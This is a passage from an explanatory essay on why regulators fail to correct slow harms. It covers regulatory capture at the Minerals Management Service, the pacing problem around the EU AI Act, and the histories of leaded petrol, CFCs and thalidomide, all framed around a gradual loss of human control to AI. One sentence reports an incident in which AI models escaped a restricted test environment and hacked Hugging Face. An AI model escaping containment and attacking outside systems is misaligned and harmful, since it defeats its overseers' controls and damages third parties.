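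### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Patent offices are a good place to test whether the revolving door biases regulators, because each examiner makes many similar decisions about many firms. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) followed US patent examiners who left to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. These examiners had granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

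On its own, this could mean that firms hire examiners who already think well of their work. But the examiners were also lenient towards other firms where they might have hoped to work, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The favoured patents later received fewer citations, a sign of lower quality. This evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard, since it includes a measure of the public interest and shows a shift away from it. The evidence that firms intended the shift is weaker, because examiners may have tried to please firms that never asked them to.

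Studies of financial regulators suggest that the prospect of a job in industry can make officials tougher. If companies value people who know how to enforce the rules, an ambitious official has a reason to show that skill by enforcing them strictly. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) compared this explanation with the view that officials go easy on future employers, using the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, although under some conditions lawyers did seem to trade favours.

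In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of US banking regulators from their published CVs. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which is hard to explain if banks were rewarding leniency. But banks may simply need more people who understand the rules when enforcement is strict, and because the figures are totals for whole states, they don't show whether the particular officials who left had been strict or lenient.

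The results may differ because employers wanted different things. A patent firm can easily see that an examiner grants its applications, whereas a firm that defends clients in court wants someone who has won difficult cases. So the revolving door does not always make regulators lenient. Predicting its effect on an agency requires knowing what conduct impresses the people who might hire its staff.

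### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, regulated the safety of offshore drilling, and it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. Many commentators called it a captured agency, and the government broke it up within weeks.

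*Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), a report by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, had already described a district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where safety inspectors routinely accepted meals, hunting trips and places in shooting contests from the companies they inspected. One inspector wrote in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". The district manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Many of the inspectors had worked on the same platforms, and some had known the companies' staff since childhood.

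The clearest link between gifts and a decision involved Donald Howard, a regional supervisor. He accepted about $6,678 in trips and other gifts from a drilling contractor and later issued an improper letter ordering the contractor to salvage a sunken rig, apparently at the contractor's own request. The letter appeared important to the contractor's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. MMS dismissed Howard in January 2007, and he pleaded guilty to failing to report gifts, not to taking a bribe. Gift-taking at Lake Charles then fell sharply, more than three years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

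Another inspector's record shows how hard it is to prove a suspected favour. He inspected one company's platforms 47 times and found 16 violations. After he began discussing a job with the company, he inspected four more of its platforms and found none. At his earlier rate, four clean inspections in a row would happen by chance about one time in five, even though they look like a favour. Prosecutors declined to bring a case.

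An informant alleged that company staff filled in inspection forms in pencil for the inspectors to trace over in ink. Investigators reviewed 556 files and found a few with both pencil and ink, but could not establish that any were fraudulent. Popular accounts have sometimes gone further than the investigators. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture*, for example, treats the falsification of safety records as a fact.

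The agency was also badly short of staff. According to the inspector general's later evaluation, *A New Horizon* (2010), it had 55 inspectors for more than 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf, compared with five for 23 in the Pacific. Fewer than 3 per cent of inspections in the Gulf were unannounced, against 92 per cent in the Pacific. Coast Guard security rules partly explain the difference, but MMS had also made special notification arrangements with certain companies.

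Staff shortages and industry pressure were hard to separate in the permit offices too. Companies pressed overworked engineers for quick decisions, and some that were refused by one district office called another. A fifth of the drilling permits the Gulf region had approved since 2005 included at least one exemption from the rules. Engineers had granted some of these exemptions without the justification the regulations required. Several of these let companies wait 14 days instead of seven between tests of the blades meant to cut and seal a well in an emergency. The inspector general could not determine whether the companies needed these delays or merely found them convenient.

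Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulatory agencies, offers a different explanation in *Reform in Real Time*. He argues that MMS favoured drilling because Congress, successive presidents and the public wanted more of it. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. Over the next 14 years they testified at one, which was mostly about drilling on land. Meanwhile, Congress passed laws to encourage offshore exploration, including a 1995 act that waived the government's share of revenue from many deepwater leases. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, they preferred growth by 15 percentage points.

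According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan also argues that the worst misconduct took place among staff who collected revenue, far from the offices that regulated safety. This fairly describes a scandal that broke in 2008, but the Lake Charles employees were safety inspectors. His evidence about Congress is stronger, although it does not rule out industry influence. Stigler would expect an industry to work through legislators, and we cannot tell from a count of hearings why legislators lost interest. A general preference for growth also does not mean that voters wanted engineers to test safety equipment less often.

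The presidential commission on the spill faulted both the industry and the government. Grossman (2011) quotes its finding that attempts to increase oversight had met regular and intense resistance. But Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said in KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011) that the regulators had lacked the expertise to enforce the rules effectively. An agency with the same engineers might therefore have missed the same dangers even if it had been free of industry influence.

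The case that MMS was captured is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Investigators established that companies gave gifts, that some inspectors had conflicts of interest and that the industry opposed stricter oversight, but they did not show that a gift or a job offer led to the blowout. Whether policy had moved away from the public interest depends partly on how one defines that interest. MMS was largely doing its job if the public interest is what elected governments repeatedly chose, but it was probably too lax if the public interest means weighing the value of the oil against the full cost of a spill. Weak capture is plausible on the second definition, though understaffing and political enthusiasm for drilling could have produced much of the same result.

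The spill also gave Congress a brief chance to act. Hearings on offshore regulation rose to 13 in 2010, then fell to seven in 2011 and three in 2012. By March 2011, Gallup respondents favored economic growth over the environment by 18 points, a wider margin than before the spill.

### An industry that knows what to resist

Oil companies knew which rules cost them money. A weekly test meant moving the drill string and losing time, so a company could ask for an exemption and measure what it saved. It is less clear what an industry would resist in a gradual loss of control to AI. If a hospital's doctors stop checking an AI system's advice, the developer sells more, but the hospital also saves money, the doctors finish earlier and patients get quicker answers. The gains are spread almost as widely as the losses, and if nobody has proposed a rule against the practice, the developer has nothing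 specific to lobby against.

Firms can still oppose regulation in general. Carpenter and Moss note that companies find it easier to unite behind a call for less regulation than behind rules that help some of them at the expense of others. An industry could therefore weaken an agency's powers or budget years before anyone recognised the harm the agency would later need to correct. This could count as capture even if no firm foresaw the loss of control, provided the industry had knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. But if regulators left the hospital alone because they had not noticed the change, or because patients and doctors liked it, the industry would not have needed to influence them.

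## The view that technology moves faster than law

A regulator can be honest, well informed and fully staffed and still fail, because it has to apply rules that legislators wrote for older technology. Suppose a town's water statute lists 40 solvents and a factory switches to one that isn't listed. If the legislature takes five years to add a solvent and the factory changes its solvent every three, the factory will have stopped using each new solvent before the statute covers it.

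### Collingridge's dilemma

It is hard for a legislature to act before a technology does harm, for reasons that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

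One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Everyone could see the dust, and road builders could deal with it, but nobody could have shown then that cars would reshape cities. By the time that was obvious, millions of people lived in places they could reach only by car.

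Ignorance alone would delay correction, but Collingridge argued that correction also gets more expensive while people are still learning about a technology's effects. In the first year that a hospital uses an AI system for treatment advice, it can switch the system off and go back to the old way. Ten years later, it may employ half as many doctors, few of whom have ever chosen a treatment unaided. A rule requiring the hospital to stop using the system would have cost little in the first year, but would then require training a new generation of doctors.

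Regulators may have less time to understand AI before it becomes entrenched than they had with earlier technologies. Tekla Emborg notes in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. But these figures exaggerate how fast the chance to act disappears, because a new user can easily stop using a chatbot, while a hospital takes years to become dependent on AI as it cuts staff and loses skills.

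Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could still change after adopting them, and to limit the harm from mistakes, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. The hospital could follow this advice by running a few wards without the system. It would not need to know in advance what might go wrong, but it would have to pay for the spare capacity every year, usually without any visible benefit.

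### Why law falls behind

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) gives two reasons for the pacing problem. Legislators write many laws as if technology will not change, and the bodies that could update those laws are getting slower. For example, a law is static if it covers a list of solvents that only the legislature can extend. The legislature has slowed if it used to extend the list within two years and now takes five.

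The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows how a fixed rule can become too broad as technology changes. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) recounts that Congress passed the act in 1986 to stop criminals from breaking into sensitive government systems, and in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Its key wording then stayed the same as computers and smartphones became part of daily life. By the 2000s, its ban on exceeding "authorized access" could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy. Courts disagreed about this for years, until the Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading in 2021. The solvent list also stayed fixed while circumstances changed, but it became too narrow.

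Legal scholars call the slowing of institutions "ossification". To make a rule, a US agency must analyse the rule's costs and benefits, answer public comments and prepare for a lawsuit. Dickinson describes agency lawyers reshaping rules to suit the judges who might review them. Some agencies avoid the process by issuing informal guidance.

### The AI Act, month by month

The EU AI Act is the best-documented case of a legislature trying to keep up with AI. According to the Council of the EU, the European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal covered AI systems built for particular purposes and, as Emborg points out, did not define general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, six days before the Council agreed its negotiating position. In the last weeks of negotiation, in December 2023, legislators were still arguing about how to treat the most advanced general-purpose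 models.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | 31 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval | 37 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 51 |
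| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. These powers took effect 63 months after the AI Act was proposed and 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Slow procedure accounts for only 39 of the 63 months. Legislators chose the other 24 in advance to give companies and authorities time to prepare, and they could have cut the total delay by more than a third by setting earlier dates.

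AI changed a great deal in that time. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, cites two studies which found that the capabilities of leading models had doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate they doubled six times between the Act's entry into force and its enforcement against model providers, a 64-fold increase. The evaluation group METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. That would mean nine doublings, or a factor of about 500, over the Act's 63 months.

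Parts of a law can still fit after a 64-fold increase in AI capability. For example, a duty to assess a model's risks can apply equally well to a model that works alone for a minute and to one that works alone for a day. Asking which provisions no longer fit is therefore more useful than judging how outdated a law is by how much capability has grown.

At least one provision of the EU AI Act has not kept up with the technology. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times reported on 27 September 2026, based on more than 20 interviews, that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises their account of an incident that July, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before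 a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act. The exemption makes sense for products that can do no harm until they are sold, but AI models can now cause harm during testing.

The long negotiation also helped, because it gave legislators time to add rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed the original proposal within 18 months, its new AI law would have lacked those rules just as ChatGPT appeared. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must now address risks that include the loss of human control. But this duty applies to each provider's own model, so it would do less about a gradual loss of control that came from millions of sensible decisions by the people and organisations using those models.

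### Has rulemaking really slowed?

The evidence that institutions are slowing down is weaker than the evidence that AI is speeding up. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined rules that the US Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. If added procedures had ossified rulemaking, the department would have issued fewer rules over time or taken longer over each one. Yackee and Yackee found only weak and mixed evidence of this, and the department could still issue many rules fairly quickly.

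Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, replied the same year that ossification was real, but that a count of all rules hides it because most rules are minor. An agency can set the dates of a hunting season in a few months and still need many years for a rule that an industry is ready to fight in court. The two findings are compatible, and rules for AI developers would usually be contested. But the study ends in 1990, so it is weak evidence about agencies today, and neither side measured how fast legislatures work.

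Some legislatures have recently moved quickly on AI. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*. The ban took effect in December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the amending law. The same law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The victims of these sexual images are easy to identify and hardly anyone defends making them, so we should expect lawmakers to act fastest on this kind of harm.

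The pacing problem can worsen even if institutions get no slower. If legislatures still need five years to pass a law, as they did a generation ago, but the technology now changes as much in one year as it used to in five, the law falls further behind. Simpler procedures would help, but they could not let lawmakers keep up with a technology that keeps accelerating.

### When opponents block the update

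Laws can also fall out of date because someone wants them to. The political scientist Jacob Hacker described this in US social policy in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). Opponents of social programmes had often failed to repeal them, but could block changes to them. As jobs became less secure and employers cut benefits, the programmes protected families against fewer of the risks they faced, and opponents could block the updates that would have restored the protection. Political scientists call this policy drift. It differs from the drift in Christiano's scenario, which comes from the pursuit of proxies.

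The US minimum wage is a simple example. Congress left the federal rate at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025 while prices rose by about half, so the wage lost about a third of its value without anyone voting to cut it. Raising it would have meant changing one number, so the delay had nothing to do with how fast Congress can write laws.

Satariano and Kang's reporting contains signs of both problems. According to their account, relayed in Parekh's (2026) *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, two members of Congress drafted a bipartisan bill in April 2026 to require safety testing. Five months later it had stalled, along with dozens of other proposals. That is a short time in Congress, so the delay does not prove much by itself. But President Trump had called AI safety risks a "hoax" and argued that regulation would help China. European commissioners had not decided whether to propose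 tougher rules, because Europe might bear the cost alone if other countries did not follow. These objections would remain even if both legislatures could pass laws quickly.

A slow procedure delays correction but eventually produces a rule. Policy drift can continue for as long as its supporters hold a veto, so it could defeat repeated attempts to correct a gradual loss of control. It also favours whoever benefits from the existing law, since they need to win at only one stage, while reformers must win at every stage. The veto holder may be an industry, but it may also be a president or a group of voters.

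### The case for restraint

Dickinson thinks legislators should usually not try to keep up with new technologies, because general laws against fraud, negligence and other wrongs already apply to them. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) gives the example of defamation. Liability has never depended on whether a person wrote the false statement, so courts can apply the same principle to a company whose AI model spreads falsehoods. A general standard such as "reasonable care" also stays useful for longer than a detailed rule. For example, a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed would still make sense if cars became twice as safe.

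Legislating in haste creates its own problems. Legislators who know little about a new technology depend on the companies that make it, and Dickinson, following Stigler, expects those companies to shape the rules in their own favour. Bad rules are also hard to remove. California once adopted a flammability rule for furniture, and manufacturers across the country began adding flame retardants that later turned out to be potentially toxic.

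The risk of capture is also a reason not to delay. If AI companies grow richer and more important to the economy every year, a law that legislators postpone until they understand AI better will face a stronger lobby. But companies also benefit from haste, because they know more than the legislature, and it is unclear whether haste or delay helps them more.

General law has a pacing problem too. Courts took 25 years to settle how the hacking law applied to ordinary computer use, even though the people it threatened had strong reasons to bring the question to court. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare reliance on laws written for other purposes to the shortcuts programmers take near a deadline. Each shortcut is reasonable, but later work becomes harder because it rests on a worse foundation. The European Commission also points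 out that a person rejected for a job by an AI system often cannot find out why, and so cannot prove that the decision was unfair.

Lawsuits suit a gradual loss of control even less well, because the harm is spread so thinly. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new systemic risks may need targeted statutes, provided these are temporary, so here they differ from advocates of regulation mainly over how much evidence a legislature should have before it acts.

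### What waiting is worth

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the idea of a real option to regulation. In finance, a real option is the right to make an investment later without being obliged to. Regulators have a similar option because they can hold a rule in reserve until they know more.

Suppose a government could spend $40 million on keeping enough doctors trained to work without AI. Dependence on AI is equally likely to cause $100 million of harm, which the spending would prevent, or none. If the government acts now, it prevents $50 million of harm on average, for a net gain of $10 million. If it waits a year and learns whether the danger is real, it spends nothing if there is no danger. If there is, it suffers perhaps $10 million of harm in the meantime, then spends $40 million to prevent the remaining $90 million, for a net gain of $50 million. Waiting is therefore better,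 with an average gain of $25 million.

The result depends on the government still being able to act after a year. If there is more than a 60 per cent chance that dependence will have become irreversible by then, the government should act now. This threshold falls as the possible permanent harm grows. If the harm is $1 billion and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is about 3 per cent.

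Waiting also helps only if the government learns something in the meantime. In the original example, if it has learned nothing after a year, acting then brings an average gain of only $5 million, half the gain from acting at once. Some AI risks will become clearer with experience, which supports Rinehart's argument. A slow loss of skills or influence may not, because it is hard to notice and measure.

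Rinehart adds that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. This holds only if a government can still respond to what it detects. Some measures against a gradual loss of control would be worth taking early even under uncertainty, above all those that preserve the ability to act. Requiring hospitals to practise working without AI would preserve that ability at a modest cost, and a government could drop the requirement later if it proved unnecessary.

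### Ways to update rules faster

One approach is to use "soft law", such as guidelines and private standards, which can be ready in months because no legislature has to pass it. Marchant recommends it for this reason in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Soft law still needs some kind of sanction. Scientists follow agreed standards for stem cell research, for example, because leading journals refuse work that breaks them. But about two-thirds of the 634 AI soft-law programmes that Marchant and a colleague examined had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Marchant also concedes that companies are less likely to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. A developer that sells more when doctors stop checking its system's advice would have little reason to correct this voluntarily.

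A code of practice supplements a binding law with details that are easier to change. The AI Act sets out the duties of model providers, and a code explains how to meet them. The AI Office can refine its reading of the code in meetings with the companies that signed it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Office discussed clauses that would let a company take more risk if its competitors released unsafe models, and said that companies could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances. This clarification did not require a parliamentary vote. But the same informality also gives companies more chances to soften the details, and a code cannot add duties that the law leaves out.

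Legislators can also let an agency update parts of the law, so the town's water agency could add the forty-first solvent to the list itself. The EU does this through delegated acts, in which the Commission changes non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Emborg supports wide delegation for AI but acknowledges that it reduces democratic legitimacy, since elected bodies no longer have to approve each change. Delegation is a good way to update lists and thresholds, but it would probably not let the Commission remove something as basic as the exemption for testing before release.

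Dickinson and Frazier favour sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. This forces legislators to reconsider old rules and would have made Congress look again at the hacking law. But a sunset clause also helps a rule's opponents, who only have to block its renewal instead of winning a vote to repeal it. Where policy drift is the problem, sunset clauses would make it worse. Dickinson and Frazier also propose "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until an agency can enforce it. These carry a similar risk, because opponents could keep the law from ever starting by denying the agency a budget.

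Finally, a law can contain duties that begin when AI reaches a certain level, so legislators need not guess when that will happen. Most such laws have defined the level by the amount of computation used to train a model. Dickinson and Frazier object that ordinary models soon pass any fixed threshold, and that computation may be a poor guide to danger. A threshold based on what models can do in tests would stay useful for longer, although developers and regulators would have to agree on the tests.

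The danger of a gradual loss of control depends on how much people rely on AI systems, which even a good test of a model would not measure. That reliance can grow for years without any new model. A legislature could instead base a legal duty on reliance, for example by requiring a hospital to retrain its staff once fewer than half its doctors could treat patients for a week without AI. Such a rule could stay unchanged through many generations of models, but hospitals would have to start testing their doctors while enough of them could still pass.

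## The view that regulators correct slow harms in the end

None of the four failures is new. Regulators of mines, food and medicines have at times known too little, lacked inspectors, deferred to industry and applied outdated rules, yet most of these industries are far safer than they were a century ago. People who expect AI regulation to follow the same course accept much of the evidence for each failure. They think the failures delay correction, but see no reason to conclude that they prevent it.

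### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest version of this argument. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but left people in charge of it. A new AI capability affects the world only after someone has built a product with it, organisations have adopted the product, and people have changed how they work, and each stage takes time. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

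If harm comes from use, regulators can step in when people start using a system, however fast the underlying models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once competed by skimping on safety, which customers and workers could not easily judge. This ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of accidents. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence.

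Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media as an exception, where regulators have been slow to act, harms are hard to trace to a product, and researchers still disagree about the effects. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A gradual loss of control would clearly belong with social media, so their best historical evidence covers a different kind of harm. They list democratic backsliding and concentration of power among the risks of AI, and call such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They argue that these risks are unlikely to be existential much less fully than they argue for their view of accidents.

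Slow adoption would give regulators more time, though AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. A gradual loss of control could also grow during that time. Collingridge warned that a technology becomes harder to undo as people reorganise around it. For example, a factory owner who had rebuilt the plant for electric motors could not easily go back to steam.

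In later essays Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on reform. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes their position as a prescription as well as a prediction, and mentions American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. In 2026 they responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They preferred resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, computer worms once caused billions of dollars of damage, and the response was better software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than restrictions on computer ownership.

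But resilience needs legislatures, agencies and many other bodies to work together. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government is bad at this after decades of accumulating veto points. They also concede that the government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called institutions an important source of stability but said they needed serious reform. Their position is reasonable, but it makes correction depend on reforms that have not happened yet.

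### Why would people not fix it?

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, made a different argument against Christiano's scenario. Anyone who employs an agent, such as a lawyer or a fund manager, loses something to the agent's hidden knowledge and hidden actions. Hanson argues that economists, who have studied these losses at length, have not found that smarter agents make them worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses.

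Suppose a household gets $100 of value from its advisers and loses $10 of it to their self-interest. If better advisers double both figures, the household's net gain rises from $90 to $180. For the household to end up worse off, losses would have to grow much faster than value, say to $150 out of $200. Hanson knows of nothing in the literature that supports this. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better by choosing stupid ministers, and he says anyone who thinks AI is different should have to explain why.

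That is a fair demand, and an explanation might start with Hanson's own list of what makes agents troublesome. Problems get worse when agents' actions are hidden, when agents are hard to replace and when they can easily coordinate. All of these could be true of many copies of one AI model, supplied by one of a handful of companies. The child monarch also has courts, rival ministers and relatives who can tell when a minister is stealing. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* states at the outset that the economists' models can test Christiano's scenario only if they capture what matters in it. Models like Baron and Myerson's leave out the shared ignorance of the scenario's late stage. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to start out sceptical, but it can't rule the scenario out.

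Several commenters under Christiano's post asked why AI should make the pursuit of easily measured goals worse. Tobias Baumann observed that organisations have always pursued such goals, and that people have usually kept the results in check to some degree. Christiano pointed again to machine learning's bias towards measurable goals, but agreed that this was not a necessary feature of AI. Rohin Shah somewhat expected the problem to be solved by default, because people would use better AI to improve their own reasoning. Donald Hobson added that an AI system in charge of traffic lights would have to cause several public outcries before it learned what to avoid, and that each outcry would make people slower to trust the next system.

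Christiano's post raises a problem for Hobson's argument. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one as a warning. These arguments all concern what people would probably do, but there is also a historical record of what they did about three chemicals.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned in October 1922, four months before the additive went on sale, that it could become a serious menace to public health. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. New York City banned the fuel, the manufacturer suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee. After a few months of tests the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it urged the government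 to keep studying the question. The government left that research to industry, and for the next four decades most of it came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive.

The geochemist Clair Patterson ended Kehoe's dominance of the subject in 1965, when he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over fuel additives. The Act also forced carmakers to cut other pollutants, and they chose to do so with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so in 1973 the EPA required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. An environmental group won a court order that forced the agency to rule on the danger to health as well, and the agency's limits on lead survived a lawsuit from manufacturers in 1976.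 By 1986 the EPA had cut the permitted amount of lead by more than 90 per cent.

Sixty-three years had passed since Clark's warning. Industry knew more than the government and paid for most of the science, and until 1970 no federal agency had the power to restrict leaded fuel. Capture probably contributed too, since the companies financed Kehoe's work and used it to resist limits. The pacing problem explains almost nothing here, because the additive stayed much the same for sixty years. The eventual correction also depended partly on luck, because carmakers would have had no reason of their own to want unleaded petrol if the catalytic converter had tolerated lead.

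### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. American shoppers began to avoid CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978.

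Then progress stalled. New calculations in the early 1980s predicted less damage, producers argued that further limits were premature, and manufacturers found more uses for CFCs in foam and electronics. No country could protect the ozone layer alone. In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software had flagged the readings as suspect. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits, at a time when it could expect to sell substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning.

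The main information problem was that the producers did not understand the chemistry either. Lobbying slowed governments down, but real scientific doubt would have slowed them anyway, so the evidence for capture is mixed. The most serious capacity problem was that no existing body had the legal power to bind every country that made CFCs. Regulation also fell behind as new uses of CFCs grew that the rules for sprays did not cover. The treaty's drafters partly solved this pacing problem by letting member countries vote to speed up the timetable for any chemical already on the treaty's list, without sending the change back to each parliament. Members used this procedure, along with amendments to the treaty, to turn the original 50% cut into a complete phase-out.

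### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as a sedative so safe that patients could buy it without a prescription. By late 1959 doctors were telling the company about patients with nerve damage, but it disputed that the drug was the cause and kept selling it. Pregnant women were also taking thalidomide, and children were being born with severely shortened limbs, a condition so rare that most doctors had never seen a case. In mid-November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz called the company to say that he suspected the drug. Grünenthal withdrew it only after a Sunday newspaper reported his suspicion, less than two weeks after his call and about two years after the first reports of nerve damage.

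West German authorities knew less than thalidomide's manufacturer and could not demand proof that a drug was safe before it went on sale. There is little sign that industry had captured them, and they had so few powers that it had little reason to. Their law had barely caught up with mass-produced medicines, but the American case suggests that the lack of powers was the greater problem. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application to sell thalidomide in September 1960. American law let her delay it by asking for more evidence, and she did so for over a year, partly because she had read about the nerve damage in a British medical journal. Industry influence did delay a wider American reform. Company opposition had stalled Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill until the press reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a strengthened version that October.

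| | Leaded petrol (US) | CFCs | Thalidomide (West Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1922 | 1974 | 1959 |
| Effective action | 1973–86 | 1987 | 1961 |
| Information asymmetry | Strong | Slight | Strong |
| Lack of capacity | Strong | Strong, internationally | Strong |
| Capture | Probable | Uncertain | Little sign |
| Pacing problem | Slight | Moderate | Moderate |

In every case, regulators at first lacked legal powers and eventually got them, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Correction was slowest for lead, where the harm was hardest to see. A child who has lost a few IQ points to lead looks like any other child, while a shortened limb is obvious.

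### What the survivors leave out

Correction stopped these harms from growing, but it came too late for many people, and much of the damage remained. More than 10,000 children were born with injuries from thalidomide, and many died as infants. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. The ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 state around 2066, according to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022.

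Such examples are also a biased sample. Suppose 30 slow harms began in the last century, and institutions corrected 18, failed to correct seven and never noticed five. Textbooks would be full of the 18, because each has a beginning, a culprit and an end. Someone who reasoned from these famous cases would put the success rate near 100 per cent, when it was 60 per cent. No count could include the five that nobody noticed, and a gradual loss of control might well be a harm of that kind.

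There are known cases in which regulators failed to correct a slow harm. Canadian inshore fishermen complained in the mid-1980s that cod off Newfoundland were getting scarce. The government had scientists, quotas and full legal authority, but it did not close the fishery until July 1992, after the stock had collapsed. The closure put about 30,000 people out of work, and more than three decades later the cod had not returned to their former numbers. Greenhouse gases are a less settled case. Scientific advisers warned the US president about them in 1965, and their concentration in the air is still rising, but many countries have cut their emissions, so regulation may yet count as a late success.

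Selection can also make regulators look worse than they were. People forget warnings that came to nothing, so a regulator who looks negligent in hindsight may have had to pick out one true warning from dozens of false ones. This excuses some delay, but it does not make regulators more likely to act on the true warning in time.

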